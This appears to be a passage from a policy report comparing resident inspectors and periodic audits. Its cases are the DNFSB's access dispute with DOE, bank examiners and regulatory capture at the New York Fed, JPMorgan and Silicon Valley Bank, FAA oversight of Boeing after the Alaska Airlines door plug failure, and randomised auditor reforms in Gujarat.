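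Seeing drafts is especially important for an overseer that can only advise. An NRC resident who learns late about a bad decision may still be able to record a violation, but the Board must persuade officials to reverse a decision they have already approved. DOE used to send changes to its safety directives through a review system in which the Board could comment, but it stopped using that system in 2026 while rewriting its basic safety rules. The papers it did not provide included a memorandum about dropping the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable".

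Four of the eight refusals concerned only Nevada, where the Board has no resident inspector and its engineer relies heavily on reports and schedules sent from the site. A resident inspector at Y-12 who no longer receives the weekly highlights can still walk through the plant and ask people what happened that week. Resident inspectors therefore give an overseer some protection when the host stops cooperating, as long as the host still lets them in.

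### More production and one Board member

The refusals came while PF-4 was moving to round-the-clock work and other weapons sites were also speeding up. In August 2025 the NNSA set up a team to improve pit production. Its charter included reducing safety analysis requirements and re-examining the controls that prevent accidental chain reactions. The Board could not get this team's draft plan. DOE also relaxed some of its radiation exposure limits in 2026, according to a Seattle Times investigation quoted in *DOE’s Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026), a page by SRS Watch, a group that campaigns on the Savannah River Site.

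In October GAO reported that staff losses had also led the NNSA to cut back its own oversight of nuclear material security, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*. DOE was therefore limiting an outside check while its internal one was getting weaker and the work was growing. The timing does not prove that DOE had something to hide, since haste, a smaller staff and a stricter view of executive power could each explain some of the refusals.

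The Board was in a poor position to resist. It had lacked a quorum since January 2025, only the second such gap in its history, and Lee had been its sole member since that October, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Malone reported that October, in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*, that the Board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations by January 2026 unless new members arrived. No new members arrived. The White House requested $45 million for the Board for fiscal year 2027, up from $42 million, so money was not the obstacle.

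Formal recommendations had not always worked either. DOE accepted a 2020 recommendation for clearer nuclear safety requirements and promised a new safety order by December 2024, but had still not issued it in 2026. Before the refusals began, a GAO official told The Seattle Times (2025) that GAO had seen no evidence of safety eroding while the Board lacked a quorum, but that this could change if the Board could no longer make recommendations.

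### The weekly reports stop

In July 2026 the Board stopped posting its residents' weekly reports, its monthly site reports and other technical documents. According to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*, the Board said it was working with DOE on the "document sensitivity review process" and did not say what had prompted this. The Board cannot settle such questions alone, because by law the Secretary decides what nuclear information is too sensitive to release.

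Something similar happened after the attacks of September 2001. That December, DNFSB (2001) announced that DOE would have to re-examine documents the department had already cleared for the public, in case they could help an enemy. At that time, the Board kept posting a log of new documents and said it would try to supply them on request.

The halt interrupted the public record of the glovebox fire at Los Alamos. On 30 July 2026 the latest report posted from the laboratory was for the week ending 26 June, when the glovebox was still out of use, according to Nuclear News' *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion*. Publication had been one of the Board's few remaining means of putting pressure on DOE. The residents could still speak to managers on site and the Board could still write to Congress, but newspapers and neighbours could no longer follow the residents'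 findings.

The residents kept working, and at least some of their reports reached the press again. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB resident inspector checks out emergency drill at Hanford* quotes a report for the week of 7 August. A resident at Hanford had watched a drill simulating an earthquake that partly collapsed the dome of a waste tank, and noted weaknesses in how crews controlled radioactive contamination. It is unclear whether regular publication has fully resumed.

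### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

In mid-September a bipartisan committee of the New Mexico legislature voted unanimously to ask Wright and President Trump to intervene. The committee called the obstruction of outside oversight and the loosening of safety rules an "urgent threat", according to nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026). On 28 October a fire at the Savannah River National Laboratory released radioactive material. SRS Watch says the Board had warned about fire suppression there. If so, the Board had the information it needed in that case but could not require action.

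DOE was still refusing requests when Connery and two campaigners discussed the dispute at a public briefing on 12 November, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). On 23 November Neugeboren reported that the Board still could not get full access to the Nevada site.

Congress ended the earlier dispute by changing the law. The Board already benefits from that change, so another dispute over the same wording is harder to fix by legislation. The law requires the Secretary to cooperate and the Board to report refusals, and leaves the response to Congress. The White House had still not nominated enough members to restore the quorum, and Lee's term ends in October 2027.

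## Examiners stationed in banks

The Department of Energy could keep documents from the Board for months. American bank examiners rarely face that problem, because the law opens nearly all of a bank's records to them, and their agencies can issue orders, impose fines and close a bank. The long-running debate in banking is about how examiners use what they learn. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2019), federal supervisors had found underlying risks at large banks before they failed in the 2007–2009 crisis, but had not always acted.

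### Who works where

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises nationally chartered banks. In March 2018 it had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks that held about 86 per cent of national banking assets, according to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). An examiner-in-charge leads the team for each bank. Some teams work in OCC offices and others at desks inside the bank. The law requires a full on-site examination every 12 months. The team carries it out as a series of narrower examinations, each on one product or risk. Between these, the examiners monitor the bank and talk to its managers, so the same people do the work of both residents and auditors.

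Examiners usually record a problem as a "Matter Requiring Attention", a written notice to the bank's directors that some practice is deficient. These notices are confidential. The public learns only of formal enforcement, such as a cease-and-desist order, so newspapers cannot follow an examiner's concerns as they followed the residents' reports from Los Alamos.

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, supervises the companies that own the banks. In 2014 the Fed had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest and most important companies, according to Eisenbach and colleagues in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2015). These staff spent most of their time on the bank's internal reports, some of which arrived daily. They also met managers regularly and asked questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

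British supervisors mostly do not station examiners inside banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, assigns a team to each large bank, but the team works from the regulator's offices and visits the bank for meetings and reviews. The regulator can also order a bank to pay for an outside expert's report on a particular subject. This arrangement reduces the risks of daily contact but makes neglect more likely. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that suffered a run in September 2007, was due a full assessment only every 36 months, the longest interval the regulator at the time allowed. In 2008, that regulator's internal auditors blamed its inadequate supervision of the bank on thin staffing, high turnover and poor records of its dealings with the bank.

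### Deference at the New York Fed

In late spring 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study systemic risk (Beim 2014, Senate testimony). The study became an inquiry into why the New York Fed's own supervisors had done so little before the financial crisis. According to *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a ProPublica investigation reprinted by Common Dreams, Beim found a culture of groupthink in which managers sought consensus and layers of vetting weakened findings. Examiners were afraid to make a mistake or contradict a superior.

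One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked him to take the remark out of the report, and he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), another reprint of the same article.

Beim's evidence was mostly what staff said about their own workplace soon after a disaster, when many had reason to blame its culture. Timidity could also explain much of it, since an examiner who fears being wrong will keep quiet whether or not he or she sympathises with the bank. The remark about three weeks is hard to explain by slowly growing friendships, which rotation rules are meant to interrupt. It fits better with a newcomer joining a team that already deferred to the bank, or with the influence of status that Kwak described. If so, moving one examiner every few years would do little, because the next would join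 the same team.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 to examine legal and compliance matters at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. Segarra said that her superiors had pressed her to change her conclusion that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings in September 2014.

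In one episode, Goldman was taking a fee to hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander, which helped Santander appear better capitalised. The senior Fed official stationed at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady" and planned to challenge the bank about it. In the meeting, the examiners raised it gently, and one of them later worried that pressing harder might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. Supervisors rely on banks to be candid, so this was a respectable reason to hold back, but the same reason could apply to any deal a bank discloses.

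The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 without deciding whether the New York Fed was captured. The dispute over Goldman's policy was partly about judgement, since Goldman had some written rules on conflicts and her superiors thought these amounted to a weak policy rather than no policy. The recordings are also selective, because Segarra chose what to record and the journalists chose what to broadcast. They are still unusual evidence of how examiners spoke when they did not expect an audience.

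The Senate held a hearing that November. Hockett (2014), a law professor who testified, cited Beim's report and two ProPublica articles on the recordings. Dudley told the senators that a supervisor was more like a fire warden than a police officer on the beat. Examiners who saw the job that way would be gentle in meetings even if they had no loyalty to the bank.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. In 2012 its London traders lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The press called one trader the "London Whale" for the size of the positions. That May, *The New York Times* reported that about 70 OCC staff and 40 from the New York Fed worked inside JPMorgan at the time, but none were stationed in the investment office.

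The Fed's inspector general reviewed the New York Fed's role and published a summary in October 2014. The New York Fed had identified risks in the unit's trading and planned to examine it in 2008 and 2010. In 2009, a separate Fed team comparing several banks recommended a full examination of the unit. The New York Fed carried out none of the three examinations and did not discuss the risks with the OCC. The inspector general blamed weak planning, dependence on a few key people, and a 2011 reorganisation in which the team lost much of its knowledge of the bank. It could not say whether the examinations would have uncovered the problems that led to the losses.

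The OCC did examine the unit in 2010 and told the bank to document its investment decisions better. According to a Senate subcommittee's 2013 report, the unit's head spent 45 minutes sternly disputing the conclusions with the examiner. The OCC did not make sure the bank fixed the problem. Early in 2012 the bank stopped sending the OCC a regular report on the unit, and the examiners did not ask for it until April. The unit broke its own risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of that year.

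Capture may explain the OCC's weak follow-up, especially after such a meeting. But JPMorgan had more than 100 examiners on site and hundreds of business lines, and the investment office was supposed to be a cautious part of the bank. Trust in a good performer and a shortage of attention explain as much here as they did at Davis-Besse. In both cases individuals noticed the warning signs, but what they knew did not reach the organisation as a whole.

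### GAO audits the auditors

GAO's 2019 report on the OCC looked for weak defences against capture and did not try to prove that capture had influenced any decision. GAO staff interviewed 69 employees who supervised large banks and read the files of three examinations. In two of the three, examiners had proposed a Matter Requiring Attention that did not appear in the final letter to the bank, and the files did not explain how the team decided to drop it. In one examination, the final letter was the ninth draft, and the OCC had deleted the eight earlier drafts, as its rules required.

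Nearly half of those interviewed said their teams met bank officials to discuss findings before the formal closing meeting, and six said these discussions could change the findings. Some interviewees said banks bypassed the team and went to senior OCC managers. Some bankers earned bonuses for avoiding formal findings, so they had a personal reason to dispute them.

An honest team could have produced the same files. In one of the two cases, the bank had already started to deal with the problem and another regulator planned to look at it. Meetings before the final letter also catch factual errors. The OCC disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations and said that recording every deliberation would take time away from supervision without improving its quality. It cited its several levels of review as the protection against capture.

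Review by several people makes it harder for one captured examiner to spare a bank, and GAO recommends it too. But according to Beim, the layers of review at the New York Fed weakened findings. A written record helps because it shows which layer removed a finding and why. The OCC eventually accepted much of this. Since 2022 its examiners have had to write down why a proposed finding did not reach the bank, and GAO now counts seven of the nine recommendations as implemented. The OCC still refuses to track informal suggestions to banks. A project to check examiners' conflicts of interest when assigning them to a bank was behind schedule in October 2024.

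### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology start-ups in California and took their deposits. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $211 billion, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The San Francisco Fed supervised the bank and knew about many of its weaknesses. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review that April. It found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued a formal finding only in November 2022. They were planning to lower its rating for that risk when it failed. Since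 the summer of 2022, supervisors had also been preparing a formal agreement to force improvements, but they had not finished it.

More time in the building would probably have added little, because the supervisors already had the information. They also had the power to act, which the DNFSB lacks. Barr blamed the delay partly on a policy change after 2018 that made supervisors feel they needed more evidence before acting. He also noted that the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3 per cent between 2016 and 2022 while the industry's assets grew by 37 per cent. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, objected that the review was one member's work, done quickly and based on unattributed interviews. Barr also had a stake in its conclusions, since he favoured stricter rules.

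The bank's chief executive sat on the San Francisco Fed's board of directors until the failure, which led to accusations of regulatory capture. The Fed's rules keep such directors out of supervision. The simpler explanation for the examiners' slow pace is that the Fed's process had them build a case in stages, while the bank's customers could withdraw their deposits in a day.

### Measuring the effect of supervision

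These cases are all failures, so they cannot show what supervision usually achieves. Economists have tried to measure that by finding banks that received more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to their condition.

The largest disruption to supervision came in 1983, when the Federal Home Loan Bank that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four neighbouring states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. Only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff went with it, and yearly examinations in the district fell by about a third. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compares lenders there with similar ones elsewhere. The district's lenders grew faster and moved into riskier property lending, and more of them failed, at greater cost to the public. Texas also had an oil and property boom that collapsed in those years, so the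 result depends on how well the comparison accounts for this. But the office did not move because of the lenders' behaviour, so this is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of closely and loosely supervised banks.

*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) examines what happened after bank regulators closed field offices. Banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash to their owners, relied more on borrowed money and became more likely to fail than similar banks in the same area. If nearby examiners had been badly captured by the banks, closing their offices should have done little harm or even some good.

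Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the fact that each of the Fed's 12 districts gives its largest banks extra attention. A bank that ranks fourth in a small district might rank twentieth in New York, and so get fewer hours of supervision there. Banks in their district's top five held safer loans and had steadier results than matched banks elsewhere, without lower profits or slower growth. But a district's largest banks may behave differently for other reasons, such as their prominence in the region.

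Rezende and Wu (2014), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared banks just above and just below the size threshold above which banks must be examined every 12 months instead of every 18. Those just above it had fewer bad loans and higher profits. This is evidence for more frequent examinations, whether or not examiners are stationed in the bank.

None of the four studies compares examiners stationed inside a bank with an equally well-staffed team based nearby. The field offices in the second study belonged to the regulators, so that study supports stationing examiners near banks rather than inside them. Most of the banks and lenders in these studies were also far smaller than JPMorgan.

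### Remedies, and what happened to them

In 2013 the OCC asked senior supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore and a former International Monetary Fund official to review its work. Their report (OCC 2013) recommended moving most resident examiners into shared OCC offices. Residents had easy access to the bank's managers and computer systems but little contact with examiners at other banks. Some below the top level had stayed with one bank for many years. The reviewers worried that these examiners "may get stale" and, without other banks for comparison, assume that the bank's controls were adequate. The review was based on about nine days of on-site work and the reviewers' experience at home, so it was more an informed opinion than a test.

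In 2014 the OCC announced that it would reduce the number of resident examiners and move the rest to another bank every five years, according to American Banker's *OCC plans to rotate resident examiners at large banks*. The reviewers returned in 2016 and judged its supervision more effective than three years earlier, though progress on their recommendations was uneven (OCC, 2016). Joseph Otting, a former banker, became Comptroller in 2017 and in his second week cancelled a plan to move examiners off site. The agency cited the price of Manhattan offices and the time examiners would lose travelling to the banks, according to American Banker's *New OCC head scraps plan to move big bank examiners off site*. Otting said that rotation and other steps already protected against capture. GAO found that the OCC's risk office had not formally analysed how the decision would affect capture. If the OCC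 had moved some teams off site and kept others in the banks, it might have produced the comparison that the studies lack.

The rotation policy was narrower than Otting's statement suggested. According to GAO, it applied to managers who made daily supervisory decisions, about 23 per cent of staff in the large-bank division. Examiners-in-charge had to change banks every five years, half the time the NRC now allows a resident inspector. Team leaders had to change positions every ten years but could take another post at the same bank. The policy excluded other examiners because of their union agreement.

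The best evidence that a change of supervisor matters comes from state-chartered banks, which state and federal examiners take turns examining on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues (2014) compared the ratings that the two gave the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often, and banks reported worse loan quality during federal examiners' turns. The economists attributed the states' leniency mainly to concern for the local economy and partly to smaller resources, and found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs in banking. Replacing an examiner with another from the same agency might make less difference than switching agencies.

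Cooling-off periods address the job offers directly. Congress imposed one in 2004, after the OCC's examiner-in-charge at Riggs Bank in Washington went to work for the bank. It bars senior examiners from taking pay from a bank for a year after leaving the agency if they were responsible for that bank for at least two of their final 12 months. Most examiners are exempt. GAO found that 86 OCC employees reported leaving for a bank or a related company between 2015 and 2017, and that 59 of them had heard of the job through personal connections or an approach from the bank. The OCC reviewed the past work of 16 and found possible ethics violations in one case. It should have reviewed three others but did not. The low count is mildly reassuring, but examiners from the same agency did the reviews, using files that often left out the deliberations.

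Reviews of one subject across several banks have the best record. In 2009 the Fed led a stress test of the 19 largest bank companies against the same hypothetical recession and found that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total. An examiner who knew only one of those banks could not have ranked it against the others. The foreign reviewers of 2013 reported that specialists at one of their agencies spent more than 30 per cent of their large-bank review time on such comparisons. Comparisons can still fail if supervisors don't act on them, as happened with the recommendation to examine JPMorgan's investment office.

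### Lighter supervision since 2025

The OCC first planned to put all its supervision into one unit, but in September 2025 it split supervision into three units by bank size, according to American Banker's *OCC reverts to tiered bank supervision, reversing earlier move*. In *Large and Global Financial Institutions*, the OCC sets the top threshold at $500 billion in assets and promises a continuous on-site presence at the largest institutions. A national bank the size of Silicon Valley Bank would fall below that threshold. Some large regional banks could therefore get lighter oversight, according to Bloomberg Law's *Some Large Regional Banks Face Lighter Touch in OCC Shake-Up* (2025).

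As of January 2026, the OCC has dropped its examination requirements for small banks except those set by law, according to American Banker's *OCC to dramatically reduce community bank regulation*. Examiners now decide what to look at based on risk. That could free them from routine work, which the first NRC residents complained about to GAO, but it also relies more on their judgement, which capture would distort.

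Other changes narrow what examiners may object to. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, proposed limiting formal findings largely to breaches of the law and practices that could cause material financial harm. The OCC's enforcement policy now has the same emphasis, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. In April 2026 regulators barred themselves from using "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity will hurt a bank, according to the OCC's *2026 News Releases* (2026). Critics had argued that the concept was so vague that examiners could use it to push banks to drop lawful but unpopular customers.

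Clearer grounds for findings should make examiners more consistent and give banks less to argue about. Clearer grounds may also delay action on weak management that has not yet caused a loss. For example, the OCC's 2010 finding about record-keeping at JPMorgan's investment office could have looked immaterial until the office's trading losses in 2012.

Banks may also get a stronger right to appeal examiners' decisions. In February 2026 the OCC proposed a board to hear these appeals, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC proposes changes to supervisory appeals process, creating appeals board* (2026). Outside review can correct unfair findings, and examiners who expect an appeal may gather better evidence. However, only the bank has a reason to appeal, so the board will seldom hear about findings that were too lenient. The foreign reviewers warned in 2013 that fear of appeals should not affect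 a bank's rating.

The Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, has also promised some tougher steps. Examiners are to check large banks' balance sheets more directly, set shorter deadlines for banks to fix problems, and use AI to reach conclusions faster (OCC, 2026). Shorter deadlines would address the main failure at Silicon Valley Bank if the OCC enforces them. At the Fed, Bowman took over supervision in June 2025 and that autumn announced a plan to cut the staff of its supervision division in Washington by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. If the studies of lost examiners are a guide, any extra risk will build up in the banks' lending over several years before it appears as losses.

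## When periodic audits fail: Boeing and the Gujarat experiment

An auditor can miss a fault because they were away when it happened, or leave it out of the report because the audited company pays them or has won their trust. Stationing an inspector on site helps only with the first problem. Audit records from Boeing, from polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat and from factories that supply international companies help to separate these problems.

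### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a panel about five feet high came off its side. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The two seats nearest the hole were empty.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, traced the failure to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the four bolts that should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards were missing when Boeing delivered the plane. The plug crept upwards over the next 154 flights, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing* (2025).

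On 1 September 2023 Boeing's staff asked for repairs to five damaged rivets beside the plug. Workers from Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage, recorded the rivets as replaced, but a Boeing inspector found that someone had only painted over them. To replace them, workers had to open the plug, which meant taking out the bolts. Nobody created the "removal record" that Boeing's rules called for, which would have listed the steps for restoring the plug and required a quality inspector to check it.

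The plug was open for at least 30 hours from the morning of 18 September. On the evening of the 19th, someone closed it without the bolts when no worker allowed to do that job was on duty. Wall panels soon covered it, and the inspector who signed off the repair on the 20th checked the paperwork but not the plane. The NTSB never learned who had opened or closed the plug.

### Seventy-six audits in a year

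The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires every aircraft maker to run a quality system, and audits the maker to check that the system works. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors carried out 76 audits at Boeing's Renton factory and recorded 68 alleged violations. None of the 68 cited the instruction that told workers when to create a removal record.

That instruction was a known problem. It ran to more than 50 pages and gave more space to exceptions than to the cases it covered. Boeing had revised it 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023 the FAA handled 16 violations involving it, nine of which Boeing had reported itself. The FAA accepted Boeing's remedies, but the problem kept coming back. The NTSB blamed the FAA's audit planning and records, which gave inspectors no good way to see that a fault was recurring. The FAA also usually destroyed its enforcement records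 after five years, although problems with the instruction went back at least ten.

Auditors are supposed to be good at finding patterns like this one and the four shut valves in the opening example. The FAA's inspectors had a decade of warnings, but their databases did not link the cases.

In *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), the Transportation Department's Inspector General found the same weakness throughout the FAA's oversight of Boeing. The FAA's own rules required 54 audits of Boeing and its suppliers over three years, and it carried out more than 300. But inspectors chose what to look at largely based on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. The database recorded a manufacturing process only if an inspector found something wrong with it, so the FAA could not tell which processes it had never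 audited. Final assembly of the 737 involves more than 2,400 processes. At one process per audit, the inspectors at Renton would have needed over thirty years to cover them all.

Inspectors rarely came unannounced or outside the first shift on weekdays. Boeing did some tasks, such as pressurising the aircraft, when fewer workers were present, and it could change its schedule without notice. Someone closed the plug without its bolts during the second shift, and panels covered it before the next first shift began, so an inspector who came only during the first shift could not have seen that the bolts were missing.

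A resident inspector would have had a better chance. The plug was open during the day on both 18 and 19 September, when an inspector walking past could have asked for the removal record. Managers had been discussing the rivets in an electronic tracker for more than two weeks, and someone noted there on 17 September that any removal needed a record first. A resident who read the tracker the way NRC residents read the control room logbook might have followed this up. I would not put the odds very high, because the factory was building about 30 aircraft a month and few people there had ever opened a plug. Boeing had records of plugs being opened on only six planes since the start of 2022.

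Other weaknesses had little to do with whether inspectors were on site. Inspectors must classify each violation as isolated or systemic, and the FAA did not require Boeing to look for the root cause of isolated ones. Over three years, inspectors classified three of 107 inspection and testing violations at the 737 factory as systemic. They classified a faulty work instruction as isolated, although Boeing used it on every aircraft.

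On the 787, Boeing's quality system required a full check of the first part that a new process produces, to show that the process works. Boeing could show a successful check for only one of the aircraft's seven fuselage sections, the only one without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did its first check on the 534th section it built. The FAA manager who oversaw 787 production did not know that these checks were missing. The FAA did not need more time at the factory to find this out, because an auditor could have asked for the documents on any visit in more than ten years of production.

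### Inspectors on Boeing's payroll

The FAA has too few people to inspect everything, so it authorises some Boeing employees to do inspections and issue certificates on its behalf. Boeing pays these employees, and their colleagues want aircraft delivered on time. After two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, the FAA took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for that model in November 2019. It did the same for the 787 in February 2022. The FAA's own staff must therefore have certified the Alaska Airlines plane. They were independent of Boeing, but wall panels hid the plug by the time they inspected the plane.

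The Inspector General examined 34 allegations, reported by Boeing, that someone had put undue pressure on these delegated inspectors. The FAA had closed only 14, after an average of 335 days each. In August 2023, FAA officials began the process of restoring Boeing's power to issue certificates, and the managers who supported this did not know that other cases were still open. The official who drafted the request said that the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved, but the Inspector General's analysis of that official's data showed that the average number of problems per final inspection of a 737 had risen by nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023. Later inspectors may have looked harder, which would also raise the count, but the figures did not support the request.

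The official may have been too trusting, as the NRC was with Davis-Besse, which it considered a "good performer". The FAA also had no written criteria for when to return the power, so nobody had to compare an official's impression with the data.

Boeing used to present finished planes for inspection whenever it chose, which left its delegated inspectors short of time when a delivery was due. When FAA staff took over, the agency reduced this pressure by making Boeing schedule inspections, which protects inspectors no matter who pays them.

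### More inspectors on the factory floor

After the accident, the FAA put more inspectors inside the factories of Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems and began hiring more than 15 others. It asked them to talk to workers directly and do extra inspections at critical points in production. It also audited the 737 line, stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production, and gave the company 90 days to write a plan to fix its quality problems, according to the FAA administrator's testimony, published by the Department of Transportation.

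Talking to workers can reveal problems that a sample of records does not. In Boeing's own staff survey in May 2024, only 47 per cent responded favourably to the statement that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024). An auditor could have requested the survey, but a worker may tell an inspector which team is lowering its standards and what it skips.

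The FAA accepted all 16 of the Inspector General's recommendations. It planned to finish assessing and improving its two databases by September 2027 and to train inspectors on them by March 2028. The additional inspectors arrived years before the FAA planned to finish fixing these records, which the NTSB and the Inspector General had criticised. Until the databases improve, the larger team may record more violations without seeing which ones recur.

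In July 2026, after an eight-month review, the FAA gave Boeing back the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). It emerged in September that Boeing had paid a $3.1 million fine for 737 production and safety violations without any announcement (Ryan 2026, *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*). When the FAA proposed that fine in 2025, it said a Boeing employee had pressed a delegated inspector to approve a 737 MAX that the inspector considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

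*Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in November that Boeing is opening another 737 assembly line and that the FAA must complete an audit before deliveries from it can start. The same month, the Inspector General began a new audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft makers and their suppliers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026). That audit may show whether the inspectors on the floor have made a difference, but their effect will be hard to separate from everything else that changed, since Boeing also revised its training and procedures and built fewer aircraft for part of the period.

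### Auditors whom the polluter chooses

FAA inspectors work for the government, but in Gujarat the plants chose and paid their own auditors. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

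Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but properly taking and analysing the samples would have cost the auditor of a typical textile plant about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

With the regulator's help, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

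- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, without warning and typically ten days later. The researchers called these "back-checks".
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

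Late in the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the usual system to compare auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles were between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the particle limit, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent were. Across all the pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent, and the table shows the remaining gap.

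In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the difference between the systems can't be due only to better auditors joining the new scheme, which paid more. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when they had a financial incentive.

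About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was also lower at plants in the new system than at the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings usually vary). Almost all of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Part of the result comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The economists give reasons to think those readings are genuine, but the estimate is less secure than the finding on false reports.

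The dirtiest plants changed most because an honest report was most likely to bring them severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than a tenth of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest auditing would probably have done less under an overseer that can only advise, such as the DNFSB.

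The experiment tested the four changes together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes' effects depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee and no back-checks could keep the extra money, and an auditor whom the plant still chose would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Pay for accuracy probably had some effect of its own, because reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped when that pay began. The research project funded the central pool, so the trial does not show what would happen if the state had to collect the money from factories. The trial also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might in time start colluding with auditors.

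Auditors were due to visit each plant three times a year under both systems. The back-checks added some outside presence, but the plants did not get resident inspectors. The same economists also ran a trial in which the regulator's own inspectors visited randomly chosen plants twice as often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that these plants complied only slightly more. The economists thought one reason was that the extra visits were assigned at random, while the regulator was good at picking out the worst polluters when it chose which plants to visit. In these plants at least, changing who hired and checked the auditor seems to have done more than sending inspectors more often.

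### Auditors who come back

Large companies often send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check things such as wages, working hours, child labour and fire safety. Either the buyer or the supplier pays for the audit. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Auditors recorded fewer violations when a team member had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, when the team was all male, and when the supplier paid.

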